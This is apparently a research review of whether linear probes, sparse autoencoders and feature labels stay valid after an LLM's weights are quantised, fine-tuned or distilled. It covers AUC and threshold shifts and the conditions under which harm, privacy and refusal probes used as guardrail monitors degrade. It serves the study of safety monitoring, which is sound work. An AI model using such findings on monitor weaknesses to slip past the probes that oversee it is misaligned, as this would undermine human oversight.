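# Do Probes and Sparse Autoencoders Stay Valid When a Model's Weights Change?

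## Probes, sparse autoencoders and feature labels, and what each one fixes at training time

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for reading the internal state of a large language model. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers the model computes while processing it. A sparse autoencoder splits the same numbers into many separate components, and a person or a second language model then writes a short label for each component. Researchers fit these tools to one checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. Developers usually change the weights later by compressing the model, fine-tuning it or replacing it with a new release. A tool is stale when it no longer performs on the updated model as it did on the checkpoint it was fitted to. Most direct measurements of staleness date from 2026, and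 many are in preprints on open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. The model's activations at a given layer are the values in the stream at that layer for a particular input.

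Information written to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a tool that reads one layer can pick up what much earlier layers computed. The stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. A direction in the stream therefore has meaning only in relation to the weights around it.

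### How a linear probe works

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes in full how to build a probe that flags harmful prompts.

1. They ran 4,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half benign, through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens. This gives one vector h(x) for each prompt x.
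2. They standardised each coordinate of the vector: zᵢ(x) = (hᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over the prompts used for fitting. Without this step, coordinates with large values would dominate.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that the score s(x) = w·z(x) + b tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for benign ones. A fifth of the prompts stayed out of the fit, and the score on these decided which layer to read and how strongly to shrink the weights towards zero.
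4. They scored a separate set of benign prompts and set the threshold T at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach. The probe flags any prompt that scores T or higher.

With 1,000 benign prompts in the last step, T sits near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts largely determine it. Other studies vary the details. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over only the last eight tokens and uses the default threshold of zero, where the regression puts the probability of "unsafe" at one half. Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, and developers already run them in products such as Google's Gemini.

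### AUC and the operating point

Suppose a probe gives five benign prompts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 and four harmful prompts the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9, with the threshold at 7. One of the five benign prompts reaches the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Two of the four harmful prompts reach it, so the true-positive rate is 50%. The probe's operating point is this pair of rates at the threshold in use.

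The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. The example has 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If every score rose by 3, the AUC would still be 0.90, but the old threshold of 7 would now flag two of the five benign prompts and all four harmful ones.

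Even before any update, a probe with a high AUC can miss many harmful prompts at a given threshold. Shire and Kim's probe on the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 had an AUC of 0.917 on Aegis 2.0, a set of safety-labelled prompts, but caught only about 40% of the harmful ones at the 1% threshold. On a second set, WildGuardMix, the probe had an AUC of 0.970 and caught 71%.

The same change in AUC also reflects a larger change in class separation near the top of the scale. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread and their means are d′ standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Tsatsos uses this relation to convert between AUC and d′. Under that assumption, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is a loss of almost a full standard deviation of separation, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 is a loss of about a seventh of one.

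### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also known as a dictionary, learns from unlabelled activations. It has two parts, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write in their basic form as:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation vector x from the model into a much longer list of numbers f(x), and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder uses f(x) to rebuild an approximation x̂ of x. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries of f(x), which pushes most of them to zero. Later designs replace ReLU with a rule that keeps only the K largest entries, or one that zeroes any entry below a learned cut-off.

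Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the few directions whose entries are above zero, plus the constant b_dec. A feature is one such direction together with the inputs that activate it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models that each hold between about 16,000 and a million features.

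Studies of updates often use three measures of quality. The simplest is L0, the average number of active features per token. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found the most interpretable features in dictionaries with an L0 between 20 and 200.

Unexplained variance (FVU) is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines it as Var(x − x̂) / Var(x). Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always predicting the average activation. A dictionary can exceed 1 on activations unlike those it was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues instead divide the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average. Their version counts a constant offset in the reconstructions as error, while the variance formula, read literally, ignores it. The difference is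 worth checking in studies of weight updates, since an update can shift all of a model's activations in the same direction.

Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction errors hurt the model itself. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure as three runs over the same text. One leaves the model untouched, another replaces the activation at the chosen layer with zeros, and the remaining run replaces it with the dictionary's reconstruction. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and

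loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_untouched).

A value of 1 means the reconstruction does no damage, and 0 means it is as bad as zeroing the activation. Values close to 1 make the dictionary look somewhat better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the model has computed up to that layer, which makes the denominator large. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with about 40 active features recover roughly 95 to 96% of the loss, but the smallest of them still increases cross-entropy by 0.365. For that dictionary, one percentage point equals about 0.07 of added loss.

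None of these measures shows that the features make sense to a person. Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 dictionaries and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. They note that, in principle, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

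### How a feature gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of features without names. There are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, first recorded where each feature was active across 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct a set of 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. One feature that was active in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "will return to" received a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement. To score a label, they gave it to a language model with other snippets and asked which snippets would activate the feature.

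A feature's label depends on the snippets used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples produces labels that are specific but too narrow, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce labels that are too vague. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quartile of activation strength. Its tests include harder cases, in which a feature with a similar direction is active and the labelled one is inactive. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, about 15% of the features never fired in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, so there were no examples from which to label them.

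A label of this kind describes the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues report a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. A weight update could change which inputs activate a feature, the effect it has, or both.

Labels can also be inaccurate on the original checkpoint. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Before blaming an update for a label's errors, a researcher therefore needs to know how often the label was already wrong.

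### What stays fixed, and what can change

Fitting the tools leaves a set of stored numbers and texts, all taken from one checkpoint.

| Stored part | What it comes from | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation statistics (μ, σ) | Activations on the probe's training prompts | Activations shift or change scale, and scores move with them |
| Probe weights and offset (w, b) | Labelled prompts | The property lies along a different direction, and ranking gets worse |
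| Threshold (T) | Scores of benign prompts | Ranking holds, but the false-positive rate moves |
| Dictionary encoder | Unlabelled activations | A feature fires on different inputs, or too often |
| Dictionary directions | Unlabelled activations | The reconstruction misses part of the new activations |
| Label text | Snippets that activated the feature | The description no longer fits what activates the feature |

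A developer can apply a probe to a later checkpoint with the first three parts unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new probe on that checkpoint (a refitted probe).

The stored parts depend on the text used for fitting as well as on the weights. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The same thresholds caught 19 to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, even though the models had not changed. A fair test of an update must therefore use the same prompts before and after it.

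Updates come in several kinds:

- Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 in place of 16, to save memory.
- LoRA trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the originals as they were.
- Instruction tuning trains a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions as a chat model.
- Distillation trains a model on outputs written by a stronger one.
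- Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn a higher reward.
- Further pretraining continues the original next-token training on more text.
- Online learning keeps adjusting the weights while the model is in use.

These kinds can overlap. QLoRA, for example, trains a LoRA addition on top of a quantised model, and a new release may follow several rounds of training. Releases can also change things besides the weights. In seven of the 18 pairs of checkpoints that Shire and Kim numbered, the model's configuration also changed, for example in how it encodes token positions, and in three pairs the text surrounding the user's prompt changed. A change in the width of the residual stream rules out reuse because the old weight vector no longer fits. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason.

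### Lost information and misread information

A frozen probe may fail on an updated model because the model has lost the information or because it now encodes the information differently. Suppose that, in two dimensions, harmful prompts sit at (1, 0) and benign ones at (−1, 0). A probe that scores each prompt by its first coordinate ranks them perfectly. An update then rotates everything by 90 degrees, moving harmful prompts to (0, 1) and benign ones to (0, −1). The frozen probe now gives every prompt a score of zero, but the two groups are as far apart as before, and a new probe that uses the second coordinate separates them perfectly. If the update had instead moved both groups to the same point, no new probe could tell them apart.

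The usual test of a frozen probe is to refit a probe on the updated model with the same labelled prompts and compare the two. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) ran this test on 42 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and random seed. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that the loss came mainly from frozen probes misreading the updated activations in the two models tested, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The equivalent test for a dictionary is to train a new one on the updated model. If the new dictionary reconstructs the activations well and the old one does not, the old directions are out of date.

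A refitted probe will use anything that predicts the labels, so its success does not prove that the original signal survived. In Tsatsos's experiments, a classifier given the text of the XSTest prompts but no activations reached an AUC of 0.728. Failure does not prove that the signal is gone either, because a linear probe on one layer can miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form or spreads across several layers.

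## How a weight update changes what a fixed probe reads

A frozen probe computes the same weighted sum before and after an update, so its scores change only if the activations do. Suppose an update moves the activations for prompt x from h(x) to h′(x). Let Δ be this movement in the probe's standardised coordinates, so that Δᵢ = (h′ᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ. The stored means and the offset cancel, and the score changes by

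s′(x) − s(x) = w·Δ = ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the movement and the weight vector w. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score as it was, however large it is. The probe's output depends only on the component of the activation along w, as Tsatsos points out.

In LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B v0.1, Shire and Kim averaged the movement at the probe's layer over benign prompts and measured its length and its angle to w. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the length was 28.9 and the cosine with w was −0.001. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, the length was 51.2 and the cosine was 0.041. The safety movement was less than twice as long, but its component along w was about 2.1, compared with −0.04 for Alpaca. The safety fine-tune also raised the false-positive rate far more than the Alpaca one did. Both movements were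 nearly perpendicular to w, which is normal in 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction has an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with any given vector. Each corpus had only one training run, and the movements were shorter at 400 steps, with lengths of 16.1 for Alpaca and 25.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Four changes and their effects

An update can affect a frozen probe in four ways. It can shift all scores by the same amount, change their spread, rotate the direction that separates the classes, or remove the information that separates them. Two formulas show which of these affect the AUC. If benign scores are normal with mean m_B and standard deviation r_B, and harmful scores are normal with mean m_H and standard deviation r_H, then

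AUC = Φ((m_H − m_B) / √(r_B² + r_H²))

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m_B) / r_B).

The AUC depends on the gap between the classes relative to their spread, while the false-positive rate depends on where the benign scores lie relative to the threshold T.

| Change | AUC of the frozen probe | Rates at the old threshold | What a refitted probe gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shift equally | Unchanged | Both rise or both fall | Nothing in AUC; a new threshold is enough |
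| All scores stretch or shrink by one factor | Unchanged | Usually change | Nothing in AUC; a new threshold is enough |
| The separating direction rotates | Usually falls | Usually change | Recovers the separation |
| The information disappears | Falls | Usually change | Little or nothing |

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts have the same spread but a mean of 1.81, which gives an AUC of 0.90. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and about 30% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags about 9% of benign prompts and 69% of harmful ones. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the threshold flags about 0.04% of benign prompts and 6% of harmful ones. The AUC remains 0.90 after either shift.

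A change in spread can have a similar effect. Multiplying every score in the example by 1.5 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 6% but leaves the AUC at 0.90. The AUC changes if the spread grows and the gap between the classes doesn't grow with it, or if one class shifts further than the other.

Real updates change both the mean and the spread of a probe's scores. Shire and Kim took the benign prompts' scores from before each update, adjusted them to match the mean and spread of the new scores, and counted how many reached the threshold. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, this estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 combinations where the actual rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% and 41%. The calculation uses the updated model's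 scores on the same prompts, so it can explain a change after the update but can't forecast it.

Resetting a probe's threshold cannot restore a lost gap between the classes' scores. Shire and Kim report that Varshney (2026) demonstrated this on constructed scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost when the scores shifted, but less than half of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened.

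If a frozen probe's scores carry a weaker signal after an update, another linear probe may still be able to read that signal in full. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that linear probes are closed under affine changes (a linear map plus a constant shift). So if an update applied the same invertible affine map to every activation, some linear probe on the new model would give exactly the scores that the old probe gave on the old model. Real updates are not that simple, but in Shire and Kim's experiments the AUC of refitted probes differed from that of the original probes by a median of only +0.002 across 16 sweeps through the layers.

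### How rotation reduces separation

Picture the activations for benign and harmful prompts as two round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their centres are a distance d′σ apart, and the frozen probe's weight vector points from one centre to the other. An update now rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ and leaves its length unchanged. Seen along the old weight vector, the centres are d′σ cos θ apart. The spread along that vector is still σ because the clouds are round. The separation therefore falls from d′ to d′ cos θ, and

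AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2).

An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.81. A 30° rotation reduces d′ to 87% of that, or 1.57, and lowers the AUC to about 0.87. At 60° the AUC is 0.74, and at 90° the probe does no better than chance. Small rotations have little effect because the cosine is nearly flat near zero. A 17° rotation lowers the AUC only to 0.89. Rotation also changes the error rates at a fixed threshold. If the clouds turn by 30° about the midpoint between them, a threshold set for 1% false positives gives about 1.4%, and the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 30% to 26%.

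The loss depends on both the angle and the distance between the centres, which can also change. Suppose the update leaves the gap along w at 1.81 and adds a gap of 1.05 at right angles to it. The line between the centres has rotated by 30°, but the frozen probe's AUC is still 0.90. A refitted probe could use the added gap and reach 0.93. The frozen probe therefore captures only 87% of the new model's separation, even though it performs as well as it did on the old model.

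Tsatsos measured the rotation in four model families by comparing each model's safety direction, which runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rotated this direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°. Distillation also rotated 38 directions built from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts, so the movement wasn't specific to safety.

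In the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts that a frozen probe should keep 82 to 86% of the separation that a refitted probe achieves. The frozen probes actually kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%. This may be because real clouds of activations are not round, and because part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weight vector. The result comes from four model families and has wide uncertainty, and probes on the instruction-tuned models did not consistently keep more separation than the rule predicts. Still, an angle of 30° is weak evidence that a probe has failed, and the AUC of these transferred probes hardly changed.

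### How far real updates move activations

How far activations move varies greatly between kinds of update. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos measured the cosine between activations on the same prompts before and after each update. Checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, from the public SimpleRL-Zoo collection, had average cosines of 0.9998 or higher, which is an angle of about one degree or less. The distilled models had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of roughly 16° to 38°. Tsatsos dropped the reinforcement-learning checkpoints because a model that has barely changed can't test whether a probe survives change. The records of this run are less complete than those of the main experiments.

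Reinforcement learning also appears to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training. They concluded that reinforcement learning changes only about 5 to 30% of a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94%. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, only 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights had changed.

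These counts depend on numerical precision. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models store weights in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, and most single steps of reinforcement learning are smaller than that. Training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes add up until some are large enough to survive rounding to bfloat16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that in one run, only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same after an optimiser step.

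The contrast with supervised fine-tuning remains under a test designed for bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used such a test and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The kind of training text may matter more than which of the two methods is used. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) note in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* that supervised fine-tuning on such text has shown the same pattern. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations used 800,000 training examples prepared with a different model, which is consistent with their much larger weight changes.

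The number of changed weights does not limit where the activations can move. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes across nearly all the weight matrices, with an average rank above 99% of the maximum. LoRA's additions, by contrast, have low rank, but once merged they can alter every entry of a matrix. Whether an update affects a particular probe depends on how it moves the activations along w, which can't be determined from the number of changed weights or the rank of the update.

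In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured the effects of fine-tuning at several depths in Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model from Google. Chopra trained four copies of the model on one task each, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth, which was trained on tool calling. Chopra then compared activations on held-out examples before and after training, both directly and through a fixed dictionary of 262,000 features that Google had trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training for an early layer and a late one.

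| Training task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations look almost unchanged, but the feature activations differ considerably. Part of this gap probably arises because the dictionary subtracts a constant vector before computing the features, which removes much of what all activations have in common. The dictionary also has cut-offs, which can turn a small change in the activations into a feature switching on or off. A linear probe has no such cut-offs, so a feature cosine of 0.557 does not estimate the damage to a probe.

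Chopra also found that after subtracting the average movement at layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the remaining variance, compared with at most 17 to 33% at layer 22. If most of the movement follows one direction, its effect on a probe depends heavily on the angle between that direction and w, so the update could affect two probes on the same layer very differently.

### Why a high raw cosine can mislead

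The cosine between two activation vectors depends most on the coordinates with the largest values. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which five equal 100 and the rest are about 1 in size. If an update keeps the five large values and replaces the others with unrelated values of similar size, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still about 0.92, but a probe that relies on the small coordinates would lose all the information it uses.

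Large coordinates of this kind are common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examined had a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates accounted for nearly all the variation in cosine similarity in the later layers of older language models. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed with a single coordinate removed explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities.

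Standardising the activations, as a probe does, makes the cosine between two models' safety directions vary less with the choice of prompts. When Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version had a cosine of 0.82, with little variation between subsets of the prompts. Without this step, the cosine averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Tsatsos doesn't state which scaling the preliminary run used for the cosines of 0.9998. However, the frozen probes' AUC, which doesn't depend on the cosine, changed by at most 0.002 on those checkpoints.

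Cosines between estimated directions also contain sampling noise. Varshney argues that these cosines are impossible to interpret without the sample size, and cites a study that reported a cosine of 0.996 for a refusal direction after quantisation but didn't report the number of prompts. Tsatsos corrected for this noise by splitting the prompts in half 200 times, and the cosines under distillation changed by no more than 0.03.

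More elaborate similarity measures can also miss changes that affect a probe's readings. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the patterns of similarity among many prompts in two models, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. It first subtracts each model's average activation, so a shift common to all prompts doesn't affect the score. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, Shire and Kim measured a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer they compared, yet the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold roughly tripled.

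## How well frozen probes still rank inputs after an update

The similarity of two models' activations poorly predicts how well any particular probe will transfer, so several researchers have directly compared the AUC of frozen probes before and after an update, with conflicting results. In Duan's experiments, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the AUC of more than 40% of the frozen probes by at least 0.05. Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their distilled and chat versions, which is a larger change to the weights, but the largest drop in AUC on XSTest was 0.011.

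### Quantised and fine-tuned chat models

Duan fitted probes for four properties on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- Harmfulness: whether a prompt from WildGuardMix has a "harmful" label.
- Privacy: whether a text contains personal information.
- Refusal: whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one.
- High stakes: whether a synthetic prompt describes a situation with serious consequences.

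Duan used at most 1,000 labelled prompts per property, 70% of them for training. Each probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five probes per layer, each on a different sample of the training prompts.

The frozen probes then ran on up to twelve updated versions of each model. Five were quantised in different ways. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each for general instructions, safety and refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more had the same LoRA additions merged into the weights, and the last was a safety fine-tune with QLoRA. Three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

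Before the main run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an unusable probe as one that ended below 0.70. Probes that started below 0.75 would have been excluded, but none started that low.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
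| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning holds for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07. Across that range, Duan counted big drops in fewer than 7% of the quantised combinations and more than 35% of those in each fine-tuned group. But a stable AUC doesn't show that a compressed model still behaves safely. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, which found that a harm probe can keep its AUC even when the compressed model no longer refuses harmful requests.

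The 1,680 fine-tuning combinations provide less evidence than 1,680 independent ones would, because they all come from eight separately trained LoRA additions, four per model, and merging an addition into the weights changes little except the arithmetic. Duan's 95% interval for the LoRA rate, 40 to 47%, is too narrow because it treats every combination as independent. In a separate check with three training seeds for the safety fine-tune, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with the LoRA median of −0.037.

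The higher rate for QLoRA is also hard to interpret. Every QLoRA combination used safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data. The difference could come from the quantised base model, as Duan suggests, or from the training data.

### Why privacy probes fell furthest

The results varied as much between properties as between updates. This table pools all twelve updates:

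| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Only 16 of the 768 big drops occurred in quantised models, so the rate of big drops under fine-tuning alone must be between 82 and 86% for privacy probes, compared with 8 to 12% for refusal probes.

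The fixed cut-off of 0.05 exaggerates this contrast because AUC is compressed near 1. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, a fall from 0.993 to 0.943 means the distance between the class means shrank by about 1.2 standard deviations, while a fall from 0.848 to 0.798 means it shrank by less than 0.3. By the same conversion, the median changes in the table correspond to losses of about 0.46 standard deviations for privacy and 0.29 for refusal. The privacy probes still did worst, because they started with much less separation and lost almost a third of it.

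Duan suggests two possible reasons why the privacy probes are weak. Personal details such as phone numbers may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily displace, and some of the fine-tunes directly retrained how the model handles personal information. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each of three updates examined more closely, including safety training. Safety training also left the refusal probes comparatively stable, although it targeted refusal. Whether an update trains a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of whether the matching probe will fail.

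A small loss of AUC can hide a larger loss among the highest-scoring prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of positive prompts caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points for harmfulness and 12 for high stakes. These figures are noisy, because 1% of about 150 negative test prompts is only one or two prompts.

Refitted probes regained a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the fine-tuned models still separated the classes, but along directions that the old probes didn't use.

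### From a base model to its distilled and chat versions

Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. The 450 XSTest prompts fell into eight groups, each containing safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups, used only those groups to choose which layer to read, and tested the probe on the eighth. In a second test, each probe had to rank 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench above 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. No OR-Bench prompts appeared in training.

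| Base model | XSTest, base AUC | Change, distilled | Change, chat | OR-Bench, base AUC | Change, distilled | Change, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

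The frozen probes ranked prompts about as well on the new models as on the old ones, and sometimes better. The separating direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the angle didn't predict the change in AUC. In the five cases where it rotated by more than 30°, four of them from distillation, AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.010.

These results don't rule out moderate losses, since the 95% intervals for the distilled models extend down to −0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.034 for Llama-3.1-8B. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow, because any two test rounds share six of their seven training groups. The agreement across four model families and two test sets is stronger evidence than any single interval.

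A frozen probe can keep its AUC after an update and still do worse than a probe trained on the new model. On XSTest, the probes Tsatsos trained on the new models had higher AUCs than the frozen ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. For instance, the frozen Qwen2.5-14B probe's AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926 on the chat model, but a refitted probe reached 0.951.

Other studies of updates from base to chat models mostly agree with Tsatsos. Tsatsos cites *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), which found that probes trained on base models often transfer to the instruction-tuned versions. Shire and Kim measured 18 combinations of update and dataset, including releases of Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, and found that the AUC at the chosen layer changed by at most 0.006. In nine of these combinations, they also replaced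 the linear probe with a small neural network, and its AUC changed by at most 0.008.

*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), a study of privacy guardrails, is an apparent exception. Shire and Kim report that its probes from Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers when applied to the model's chat version. On the same pair of models, Shire and Kim's harm probe had an AUC of 0.909 before the update and 0.913 after it. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold, so accuracy could fall while AUC stays about the same, even for a single probe. The two studies also monitored different properties.

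### What a transferred probe may be reading

A probe that mostly detects alarming words may keep its AUC after an update even if the model's representation of harm changes, because the update doesn't change the words in the prompt. Tsatsos's comparison with a text-only classifier shows how much of the ranking wording alone could explain.

On XSTest, the base models' probes beat the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On OR-Bench, the same classifier reached an AUC of 0.640. The probes beat it by only 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. For the Llama model, the confidence intervals of the probe and the classifier overlap.

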